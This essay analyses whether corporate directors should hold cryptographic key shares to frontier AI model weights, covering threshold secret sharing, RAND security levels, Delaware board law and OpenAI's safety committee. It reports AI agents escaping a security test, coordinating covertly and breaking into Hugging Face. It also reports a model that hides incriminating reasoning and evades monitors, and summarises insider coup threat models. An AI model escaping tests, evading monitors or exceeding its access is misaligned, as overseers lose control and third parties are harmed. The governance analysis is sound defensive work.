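# Corporate board directors as holders of key shares to frontier AI model weights

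## What a key share controls and what a director is

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is stored as a large file of numbers, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model. The company that trained the model can encrypt the file so that nobody can read it without a cryptographic key. It can then split the key among different people, who must act together to use the key. Each piece is called a key share, and each person who holds one is a keyholder.

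The company's directors could be among those keyholders. The arrangement is hypothetical, and whether it would work depends partly on cryptography and partly on company law. The cryptography determines how many keyholders must agree, but not whose interests they must serve or who can replace them. Most of the difficulty lies in those last two questions.

### Weights and the people who can reach them

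The numbers in the file are the model's weights. During training, a program adjusts billions of these values in small steps to improve the model's output, and the values hold what the model has learned. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a copy costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The company's monitoring runs on its own servers, so it would not cover a stolen copy running elsewhere.

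Encryption reduces the amount of data that a company must guard most closely. RAND sets out five levels of security, from basic good practice to protection against the most capable states, and at level 2 it calls for encryption of 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated key management system. A 256-bit key is one of about 10^77 possible numbers, so guessing it is impractical. The key takes up only 32 bytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The company still has to guard the encrypted file, but who can use the key becomes the more pressing question.

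If one person can unlock the weights alone, whoever controls that person controls the model. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in sensitive jobs. An adversary can also pose as someone whose cause the employee already supports. The catalogue also covers access that the organisation's own leaders grant, often covertly and sometimes for money.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, treats leaders as the main danger. Anyone trying to take power by force has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed one person would remove that obstacle. Employees at AI companies have had access to "helpful-only" models, which are versions with few safeguards. Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as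 models become more dangerous, but doubts that the restrictions would bind a chief executive, who could ask for an exemption on ordinary grounds such as productivity or legal liability. A chief executive with exclusive use of such a model could have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including any that an army later bought.

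Forethought therefore counts senior executives as the most significant threat to a company's internal security and concludes that the defences must hold against them too. The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. But a key that no one person can use is worth having even if a coup is doubtful, because it also guards against an executive who sells a copy of the weights or gives one up because somebody has threatened his family. Forethought itself raises a harder objection, that a leader seeking power could remove many of the safeguards along the way, and splitting a key achieves little if the chief executive can order the staff to put it back together.

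### How to split a key

The standard technique is threshold secret sharing. Its best-known form, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that many straight lines run through one point but only one runs through two.

Suppose the key is the number 12 and the company wants any two of three keyholders to be able to recover it. The company draws a line that has the value 12 at x = 0, with a slope that it picks at random. Here the slope is 5:

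f(x) = 12 + 5x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means taking the remainder after division by 17. The first keyholder's share is the value at x = 1, which is 12 + 5 = 17, leaving a remainder of 0. The second's share is the value at x = 2, which is 22, leaving 5. The third's share is the value at x = 3, which is 27, leaving 10. The company then destroys its record of the line and of the key.

Now the first two keyholders meet. Their points are (1, 0) and (2, 5). The line rises by 5 in one step, so one step back from x = 1 its value is 0 − 5 = −5, and −5 on a clock of 17 is 12. They have the key. The first and third keyholders could do the same with (1, 0) and (3, 10): the line rises by 10 in two steps, which again gives a slope of 5. (Where a division does not come out evenly, clock arithmetic has a substitute. Because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by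 9.)

A single keyholder learns nothing about the key. The second keyholder, for example, knows that the line passes through 5 at x = 2. A key of 1 would require a slope of 2, and a key of 0 would require a slope of 11. Each of the 17 possible keys has exactly one slope that fits, and the company chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the keyholder has. Cutting the key into two halves would be much less secure, because each half would reveal half of the digits.

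A real scheme works the same way but replaces 17 with a prime larger than any possible key. If more than two people must cooperate, it also replaces the line with a curve. For a threshold of k people, the company picks a polynomial of degree k − 1. It takes k points to determine the polynomial, because fewer leave every key possible. The basic method does not detect a false share. If the second keyholder submits 6 instead of 5, the result is 11, with no sign that it is wrong. Later versions add a check.

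With a threshold of k of n, the smallest group that can use the key has k members. The smallest group that can prevent its use, called the blocking group, has n − k + 1 members, because the key remains usable as long as k keyholders are willing, and n − k + 1 refusals leave only k − 1.

| Threshold | Smallest group that can unlock | Smallest group that can block | Shares the company can afford to lose |
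|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

For a fixed number of shares, increasing k makes theft harder and refusal easier, and leaves less room for accidents. RAND's level 5 rules out any back-up route to the keys, so losing a key means losing the data permanently. Under such a rule, the last column of the table is the only margin if a keyholder dies, falls out with the company or loses the device that stores the share.

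### What the key can and cannot gate

"Control of the weights" covers several different acts, and a split key does not suit all of them equally well.

The simplest thing a key share can control is decrypting a back-up of the weights. If this requires three keyholders, someone who steals the disk can't read the weights without them. Back-ups rarely need to be decrypted, so the inconvenience is small.

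Exporting the weights, for example to set up a new data centre, is also rare, and more dangerous. It is perhaps the action best suited to control by a threshold. At RAND's level 3, the first of its levels designed with insiders in mind, several people must approve each full copy, and one of them should be a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval is recorded and covers a fixed number of copies. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

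Alteration of the weights is harder to control, because anyone who can legitimately decrypt a file can also change it and encrypt it again. To control alteration, a company would need a separate signing key. Its servers would load only weights with a valid digital signature, and it would take k keyholders to produce that signature. Forethought suggests a less strict measure, in which the company takes a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training, saves it in several safe places and regularly compares it with the weights in use. This would detect tampering but not prevent it.

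Keyholders might also control whether anyone can run a version without safeguards. Forethought lists multi-party permission as one way to restrict access to such versions, alongside logging all use of them and, more radically, not training them. The issue arises mostly inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report on the AI systems that companies deploy internally, observes that an internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one. If the unsafeguarded version is a separate set of weights, the company can give it its own key. But some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and an engineer can switch those off without using a key. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new material, is another gap. Forethought points out that any fine-tuning could produce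 a model that departs from its intended behaviour, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. A company that required several keyholders to approve every such run would nearly halt its own research.

The largest gap in the keyholders' control is the copies that the company has already decrypted. In an ordinary installation, a model serving customers has its weights in readable form in the memory of the processors that run it. The keyholders may have approved loading those weights months ago. Staff who can reach the machines no longer need the key, and refusing to use a share does not remove the weights from memory. RAND makes the same point about copies in general, noting that a thief can take a less secure copy however well the main one is protected. Its level 2 calls for either blocking untracked copies that researchers may make on the company's internal servers or searching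 for them.

RAND recommends protecting working copies differently, by letting staff reach the weights only through narrow software interfaces. One version caps how much data can leave the secure system. A researcher might have a quota of one gigabyte a month, while some frontier models in 2024 were already a terabyte or larger. Measures like these help keep the weights from leaving the system day to day, and a key share contributes nothing to them. A public service also has to start new copies of the model as demand rises, perhaps many times a day, and no group of part-time directors could approve each one.

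The key also cannot stop someone from misusing the running model through ordinary requests, and it does not cover the next model. People with the code, data and computers can train new weights and encrypt them under their own key, or leave them unencrypted, unless a separate rule requires them to bring the new weights into the scheme.

### Rebuilding a key and approving an act

There are two ways to put k people in charge of a key, and the choice between them matters more than the value of k.

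In the textbook version, the keyholders bring their shares to a computer, which combines them to rebuild the key and decrypts the file. The complete key is then in one place, and anyone who controls the computer can copy it and no longer needs the shares. A single legitimate use, on a machine that the company's own staff administer, can therefore end the protection without any keyholder noticing.

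The alternative is to leave the key whole inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key but does not give it out. Each keyholder signs a particular request, such as sending one copy of a named model to a named data centre, and the device carries it out once it has k valid signatures. No keyholder sees the key, and an approval for one act cannot be used for another. The keyholders have their own signing credentials rather than pieces of the key, but the numbers needed to unlock or block are the same. (A third technique, threshold cryptography, lets each keyholder's device compute with its own share and combines only the results, so the key is never assembled anywhere.) Approval of single acts is the better design for directors because they can read and understand what they are approving. Its weak point is whoever configures the device. An administrator who can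 lower k from three to one, or add names to the list of approvers, can get a request approved without having to persuade anyone.

Secure hardware can also narrow the gap that working copies leave. At RAND's security level 4, the key originates inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, and never leaves it. Only code that the company has audited and signed in advance may run there, and that code can return the model's answers but not the weights. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for production use. Level 5 puts the weights themselves inside purpose-built devices, though RAND knew of no existing example.

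The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI safety, and the startup Mithril Security have built a proof of concept along these lines. In their scenario, a model's owner leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines without direct access to the weights. The owner receives trustworthy readings of how much computing the borrower is using. Applying this to a frontier model that serves the public would be a large step, but a key share would need this kind of technology before a director's refusal could affect a model in daily use.

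### What laboratories say about access by several people

The general principle is not controversial among AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called "two-party control" necessary in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) and compared it to the two keys that open the most secure vaults. In the design it described, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, for a limited time, and gives a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It said that large technology companies already worked this way to reduce insider risk, and that Anthropic was still putting the controls in place.

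The second person in that design is a coworker. Requiring a coworker's approval is a sensible check on a rogue engineer, or on a hacker who has taken over an engineer's account. It is a much weaker check on the chief executive, because the engineer and the coworker both work for the chief executive and would risk their careers by refusing an order.

It is harder to establish whether laboratories try to defend against their own executives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Version 2.2 defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access, and it did not require the company's ASL-3 security standard to stop such people. The definition depended on access rather than rank, so on a plain reading it included a chief executive who could request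 access. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and outsiders have little information for judging what any laboratory does today. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies deploy their systems internally.

RAND recommends that, at level 3, a senior executive be among the people who must approve a full copy of the weights. At level 4, it recommends that employees have clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to outside bodies such as the FBI in case a senior company official is involved. These recommendations are consistent only if no executive's approval is ever enough on its own. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

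### Boards, directors and stockholders

If the chief executive's coworkers are too dependent to act as a check, the obvious alternative is the board of directors, which has final authority over the company's business. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. It acts as a group, normally by majority vote, and a single director has no general power to give orders to the staff.

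An executive director is a board member who also has a management job in the company, typically the chief executive. An executive director with a key share is an insider, the kind of person Forethought wants the defences to hold against. In a 2-of-3 scheme, a chief executive with one share needs the help of only one other holder.

An outside director is neither an executive nor an employee, but may still have ties to the company as a large investor, a former executive or an old friend of the founder. Most outside directors have other work and depend on management for much of what they know about the company.

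A committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the board delegates a particular job, such as checking the accounts or reviewing safety. The board sets the committee's powers, which in some companies include a say over the release of new models.

Stockholders own the company and elect its directors, but they do not run the business. Each stockholder's say depends on the number and type of shares they own. These shares of stock are unrelated to key shares, so a director can have a key share without owning any stock, and a stockholder who owns half the company may not have one.

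Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit, and what it requires can differ between laboratories. Directors of an ordinary American company owe this duty to the company and its stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit written into its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI fit neither description in November 2023, when, TIME reported, its directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

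No AI lab appears to have said publicly that its directors hold key shares, and there appears to be no published proposal that they should. Forethought recommends both multi-party permissions for unsafeguarded models and strong, independent boards, but does not propose that directors hold the permissions. Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise how a company uses its own systems, but this would be a new body, separate from the board that stockholders elect. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-review article, comes closest to involving the board itself, with a section on a mandatory board committee for security and safety at AI startups.

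## The case for choosing directors

A key share does most good in the hands of someone who can refuse the chief executive without losing a livelihood. The case that directors are such people rests on four claims:

1. Directors already have authority over the company.
2. They owe duties that a court can enforce.
3. Outside directors do not run the company's daily operations.
4. They can demand the information they need to judge a request.

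If all four claims hold, outside directors look more suitable than engineers, who answer to management; executives, who are insiders; or a hired custodian, who would know little about the company. Each claim has a weakness, and the weakness in the claim about information is the hardest to fix.

### Testing the four claims

The board already has authority over the company, so directors can hold key shares without giving an outsider control of company property, and they can refuse a request to unlock the weights without defying a boss. But that authority belongs to the board as a group, while each key share belongs to one person. If all five keyholders must agree, each director has a veto they would not have in a board vote. If two of five are enough, a minority can unlock the weights against the wishes of the other three. A company can avoid both problems by setting the threshold at a majority.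 With a threshold of three of five, three directors can unlock the weights and three can block the unlocking, just as three of five votes can carry or defeat a motion.

The argument from directors' legal duties is strongest where a director is corrupt. A director who sells a key share, or knowingly helps someone steal the weights, breaches the duty of loyalty. Stockholders can usually sue over such a breach on behalf of an ordinary corporation. For a Delaware nonprofit, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But the people a stolen model would hurt the most generally cannot sue the directors for breaching that duty, and American courts rarely punish directors for an honest decision that turns out badly. The duty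 therefore guards against bribery better than against poor judgement. Executives owe similar duties, so the argument favours both groups over an outsider bound only by a contract, but does little to favour directors over executives.

Because outside directors are removed from daily operations, a company can have them approve the export of a model and engineers carry it out, so that neither can export it alone. But outside directors can still have commercial ties to the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI-policy advocates that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that chief executive Sam Altman was the only manager on OpenAI's board, but that most directors had commercial ties to the company or interests in the sector. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers.

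How much such ties matter depends on the request. A bank's chief executive has nothing obvious to gain if an insider steals the weights, and may have a lot to lose. If the request is to unlock a risky model for a profitable launch, the same person might have a reason to agree. Customers' executives are therefore better suited to guarding against theft than to slowing a release.

Directors can question managers and ask for documents, but they have to know there is something to ask about. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that the agents had been trading messages on an improvised board since May. A team at OpenAI noticed this but didn't understand what it meant, and after the attack the company took a week to realise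 that its own models were responsible. Until then, management could not have told the directors. In other cases, management may have known more than it acted on. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

Directors can also hear from staff directly, if staff are willing to talk. In October 2026, three safety employees wrote to the board's safety committee and two other oversight bodies after OpenAI dismissed them the week before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that the dismissals, and the way the company communicated them, had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but any board that relies on candid employees faces the risk that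 fear will keep them quiet.

A key share would solve part of this problem. A director who has only a right to ask questions must persuade colleagues to wait for the answers, while a keyholder can withhold a signature until they arrive, without having to prove that anything is wrong. This helps when management is slow or evasive about something it wants approved. It does not help when an answer is false but convincing, or when no request reaches the keyholder, as when agents escape from a test.

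### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The closest existing arrangement is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman and the outside directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as members. According to Fortune (2024), its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board.

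By September Altman was no longer on the committee, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* later reported, and a spokesperson declined to comment on why. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, Peters reported in The Verge. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before each major release, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed their concerns.

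The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI in exchange for not objecting to its restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the main commitments. The committee oversees the safety and security of model development and deployment. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as the company's directors. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

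Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the result as a veto over new models. The extent of the veto is uncertain because part of it rests on a contract that OpenAI has not published, and Not For Private Gain points out that the company has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. The attorneys general clearly had public releases in mind. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must also consent before weights are copied to a new data centre or staff use an unreleased model, both of which a key share could control.

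The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model. He added that its requests for more data had held a model back many other times, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript, is the best available evidence that directors can extract information and act on it. But he did not identify the models or the reasons in the quoted testimony, and the committee may have met no resistance because it never asked for anything that management badly wanted to refuse.

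In September 2026 the committee gained a member with unusual technical expertise, Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation's notice lists him as a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The notice also states that, in his government role, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

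Christiano takes the risks of AI seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, but warned that these figures expressed a belief and did not come from a model. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, a test that the committee's own work does not yet meet.

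### Who decided what in 2026

OpenAI made three large safety decisions in 2026 that might reflect the committee's work. It released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, paused some training, and later held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

On paper, management makes such decisions and the board can overturn them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could cause severe harm, leaves every final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, including whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but management can decide without one. The board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and require reports.

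That version dates from April 2025, before the committee acquired its present powers. Some press accounts now describe the committee as the ultimate decision-maker. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that appears to draw on TechCrunch, that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra's. The two descriptions are compatible if "final say" means that the committee could have stopped the release, but not if it means that the committee had to approve it.

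Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August OpenAI told reporters it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed who made that decision.

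OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It also described the pauses. OpenAI had stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. The document attributes all these decisions to "we" and does not mention the committee. Neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release two days later. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the rating to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

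OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, again attributes the training pauses for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the decision to hold the model back, to "we". It says that the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that the committee oversees them, but not whether either body did anything in these cases.

So the public record does not establish whether the committee or management made any of the three decisions. Management announced and explained them, and the company's written policy gave management the authority to make them. But the lack of public reports of the committee's involvement is weak evidence that it wasn't involved. Its two formal requests for delay became public through testimony in a lawsuit, and it could also have intervened over Astra without announcing it.

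### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises a board committee at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth layer is an independent committee of directors, which oversees the teams running the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

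The promise is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu summarised the terms as inviting the companies to police themselves. The promise would still make OpenAI's arrangement less unusual. A committee that hears directly from an outside auditor also relies less on management for information, which strengthens the claim that directors can learn what they need to know. Nothing in Mascellino's account gives the committee an express power to halt a release or a share in a key. A duty to see that problems are fixed might imply some power to stop work, but the companies have left each board to decide how much.

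In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice but argued that the access fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI already had a safety committee, and it is unclear whether any other signatory has named a new one to comply with the accord.

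### Reports, halts and keys

The same directors could serve on a committee that receives reports, serve on a committee that can order a halt, or hold keys that are needed to access the weights. These arrangements differ in what happens when the directors are absent or when management ignores them.

| What the directors can do | If they do nothing | If management ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Work continues | Work continues, perhaps without their knowledge |
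| Order a halt | Work continues | Staff must choose whom to obey, and a court may have to decide |
| Withhold keys needed for access | The weights stay locked | The weights stay locked, unless someone has a working copy or can alter the approval system |

The accord offers the powers in the first row of the table and possibly those in the second. OpenAI's committee has the second-row powers, at least for releases. The third-row powers remain hypothetical.

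A committee that can order a halt (the second row) has to notice a problem, agree on it and issue the order before the model goes out, while keyholders (the third row) can stop an act by not approving it. Blocking by default suits exports and back-ups, where a wrong approval may be irreversible and a wrong refusal usually causes a delay of a few days. It suits a public release less well, because the company may already have decrypted the weights by then. For that decision, OpenAI's committee is better off with its power to order a halt.

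OpenAI does have some of the technical pieces. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists encryption and "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased weights, so several people must approve access to them. The company added encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, for Astra and similar models. It also has a committee of directors who can stop a release, but its published descriptions do not connect the committee to the approvals. Connecting them would require only a small technical change, adding directors to a list of approvers, but it would greatly change who can refuse management.

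### Availability, knowledge and exposure

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's safety committee consists only of part-time board members, and there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them. Some directors have demanding jobs elsewhere. Vélez is chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank, and Vince of the financial services company BNY, as the OpenAI Foundation announced when they joined its board. Neither appointment was to the safety committee, but a company that drew its keyholders from the whole board would be relying on directors with jobs like theirs.

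Suppose that each of five directors has an 80 per cent chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others. If the threshold is three directors, enough will respond in that time about 94 per cent of the time. The figure drops to 74 per cent for a threshold of four and 33 per cent for all five. Real directors' responses are not independent, since they take the same holidays and may all be travelling to the same board meeting, so the true figures would be worse.

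Whether an hour's delay matters depends on why the company needs the key. Restoring a damaged model from an encrypted back-up could be urgent, and stopping a dangerous one certainly could be. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend. Staff should therefore always be able to shut a model down at once without a director's key, and the keys should be needed only to restart it or to move the weights.

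Directors need less technical knowledge to judge an export than to approve a model for use. For an export, they need to know which model is going where, how many copies the company will make, who will have access and why. A banker or a general can follow that, as long as the device they sign on shows the real request. Approving a model for use can involve conflicting evidence. In its release-day statement for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model stayed within its authorised limits better than its predecessor, but also that it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Weighing those findings requires someone like Kolter or Christiano, or expert staff who report to the committee and not to the chief executive.

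Directors' names are public, so they are easy to find and threaten. They travel and work from home, and few are protected as well as a laboratory's servers. But a thief facing a 3-of-5 threshold must bribe, deceive or coerce three of them, which is far harder to do quietly than corrupting one employee. Holding a share away from the company also protects it if the company's systems are breached. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to that company's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. They could not have read a share that a director kept on a separate device with no connection to those systems.

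If the director then keeps the device in an office safe, the insiders whom the scheme is meant to restrain could reach it, and if the director keeps it at home, a burglar could. A bank vault would protect it from both, but the director could not get to it when the bank is closed.

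## How a director's key share differs from a board vote

A director who takes home a device holding a key share can help unlock the weights, or decline to, without hearing from any other director. Company law does not give individual directors that kind of power.

### How a board makes a decision

OpenAI and many other large American companies are Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter is the founding document a company files with the state. It outranks the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules.

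A board can decide something by voting at a meeting or by unanimous consent without one. At a meeting, section 141(b) requires a quorum of more than half of the board's seats, and a motion passes if more than half of the directors present vote for it. The charter or bylaws can raise either figure, and can lower the quorum to as little as a third of the seats. Without a meeting, section 141(f) requires every director to consent in writing or electronically, so the board has not made a decision if eight of nine directors agree by email and the ninth doesn't reply.

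Courts take these rules seriously. George Farley was the last director left on the three-seat board of a defence technology company when, in 2016, he issued himself 25 million shares of stock and awarded himself a salary of $150,000. Both acts were invalid, as Laster (2020), in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, ruled for Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. The quorum depends on the number of seats, including empty ones, so Farley needed a second director. Signing a "unanimous" consent by himself did not help, because a consent also needs enough directors to make a quorum. With rare exceptions, a board that has shrunk below its quorum can only fill its vacancies. (Laster left open whether the court might validate Farley's acts afterwards, under a separate provision.)

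Empty board seats do not change a cryptographic threshold. If resignations left four directors on a nine-seat board, they could not pass a resolution to export a model's weights, but any three of them could still unlock the weights if the threshold were three.

A majority of directors can agree on a decision without making it validly. In June 2007, three of the four directors of U.S. Energy Systems agreed to dismiss the fourth, chief executive Asher Fogel. They confronted him just before a meeting that he thought was about hiring a financial adviser, and told him that evening that he was dismissed. Two days later, Fogel called a stockholders' meeting to vote on replacing them. The board formally voted to dismiss him only after that. In *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems, Inc., et al*, Chandler (2007) decided that the first dismissal was void, so Fogel had still been chief executive when he called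 the meeting. A board meeting, unlike a poll of directors, lets them exchange views and perhaps change their minds. Chandler called meetings "a substantive protection" and more than a technicality.

A device that collects signatures one at a time polls the directors. It can show that five of nine approve a request, but not that those five have listened to the other four. If all nine signed the same request and the company filed their signatures with its minutes, they would probably also have given the written consent that section 141(f) requires. If only eight signed, the board would not have made a decision, even if every signature were cryptographically valid.

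The device also cannot verify who is using it. A director may not send somebody else to vote, because the other directors are entitled to that director's own judgement. But a busy director could give the device and its passcode to an assistant, and the signature would look the same.

A single director can lawfully act alone as a committee of one. Under section 141(c), the board can create such a committee and give it nearly all of the board's powers. A board could therefore authorise one director to approve exports of weights. That director's authority would come from the board's resolution and be subject to any limits in it.

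A board majority can also use a committee to exclude a director. In 2025, the three outside directors on the five-member board of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, feared that its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, was preparing a staff walkout. They formed an executive committee of themselves, excluding a director who they thought would pass information to Demoulas, and then suspended and later dismissed Demoulas. Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, upheld their actions but warned that a director whom colleagues excluded for a long time might have a good claim against them. Excluding a director who holds a key share is harder, because the director would still have the share and, under a high enough threshold, the committee would need that director's signature.

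### Bound and discretionary keyholders

Keyholders are *bound* if the company requires them to approve any export of model weights that the board has validly authorised, such as a copy to a new data centre. They are *discretionary* if the company leaves them free to refuse such an export.

A bound keyholder has no more say over the export than any other director, but the share adds a check that the board really made the decision. A chief executive who tells the staff that the board has approved an export may be mistaken or lying, and the staff may have no easy way to find out. A keyholder either attended the meeting or can phone somebody who did, and can then check that the request on the device matches the resolution.

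Reading the minutes would be a weaker check. Market Basket's corporate secretary, who usually drafted the board's minutes, was also Demoulas's personal lawyer and testified that she wrote them to protect management. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors who rely in good faith on the company's records are "fully protected". A keyholder who trusted false minutes would probably not have to pay damages, but the weights would still be gone.

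Bound keyholders should refuse to use their shares if there is no valid resolution, for example because some directors had no notice of the meeting. Refusing to carry out a valid resolution is much harder to justify. The director has had a chance to persuade the others and failed, and is now using a share the company entrusted to them to block the company's own decision. This would break the terms on which the director accepted the share. Unless the resolution called for something illegal, it would probably also breach the director's duty to the company, though this is untested for key shares.

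If the keyholder and the board disagree about whether a resolution is valid, a court may have to settle the dispute, and the weights might stay locked in the meantime. Fogel's case took until December, more than five months after the confrontation. Delaware's judges can move faster if the company shows that a delay would do irreparable harm.

A discretionary share adds much more to a director's vote because it can let a minority stop the majority. A director who refuses to use the share is not disobeying the board if the share's terms allow refusal. But if the board set those terms by ordinary resolution, it can change them the same way. A majority that wanted to export the weights could first vote to bind the keyholders to the board's decisions, or order staff to remove the dissenters from the device's list of approvers. Removing dissenters would be harder if the company had split the key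 itself, because issuing new shares would take k of the old ones unless somebody had kept a complete copy. The dissenters could then withhold their shares, but they would be defying the board and could expect to lose in court. A discretionary share is secure in law as well as in practice only if the power to refuse comes from a source that a bare majority of directors cannot change.

### Writing a veto into the charter

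The charter is the obvious place to give a minority of directors the power to block an export of weights, because changing it normally takes the approval of both the board and the stockholders. The simplest method is to require more than a majority vote, which section 141(b) allows. If the charter required seven votes out of nine to export weights, any three directors could block an export. If it required all nine, each director would have a veto. Bylaws can set the same requirement but protect it less well, since many charters let the board amend the bylaws by itself.

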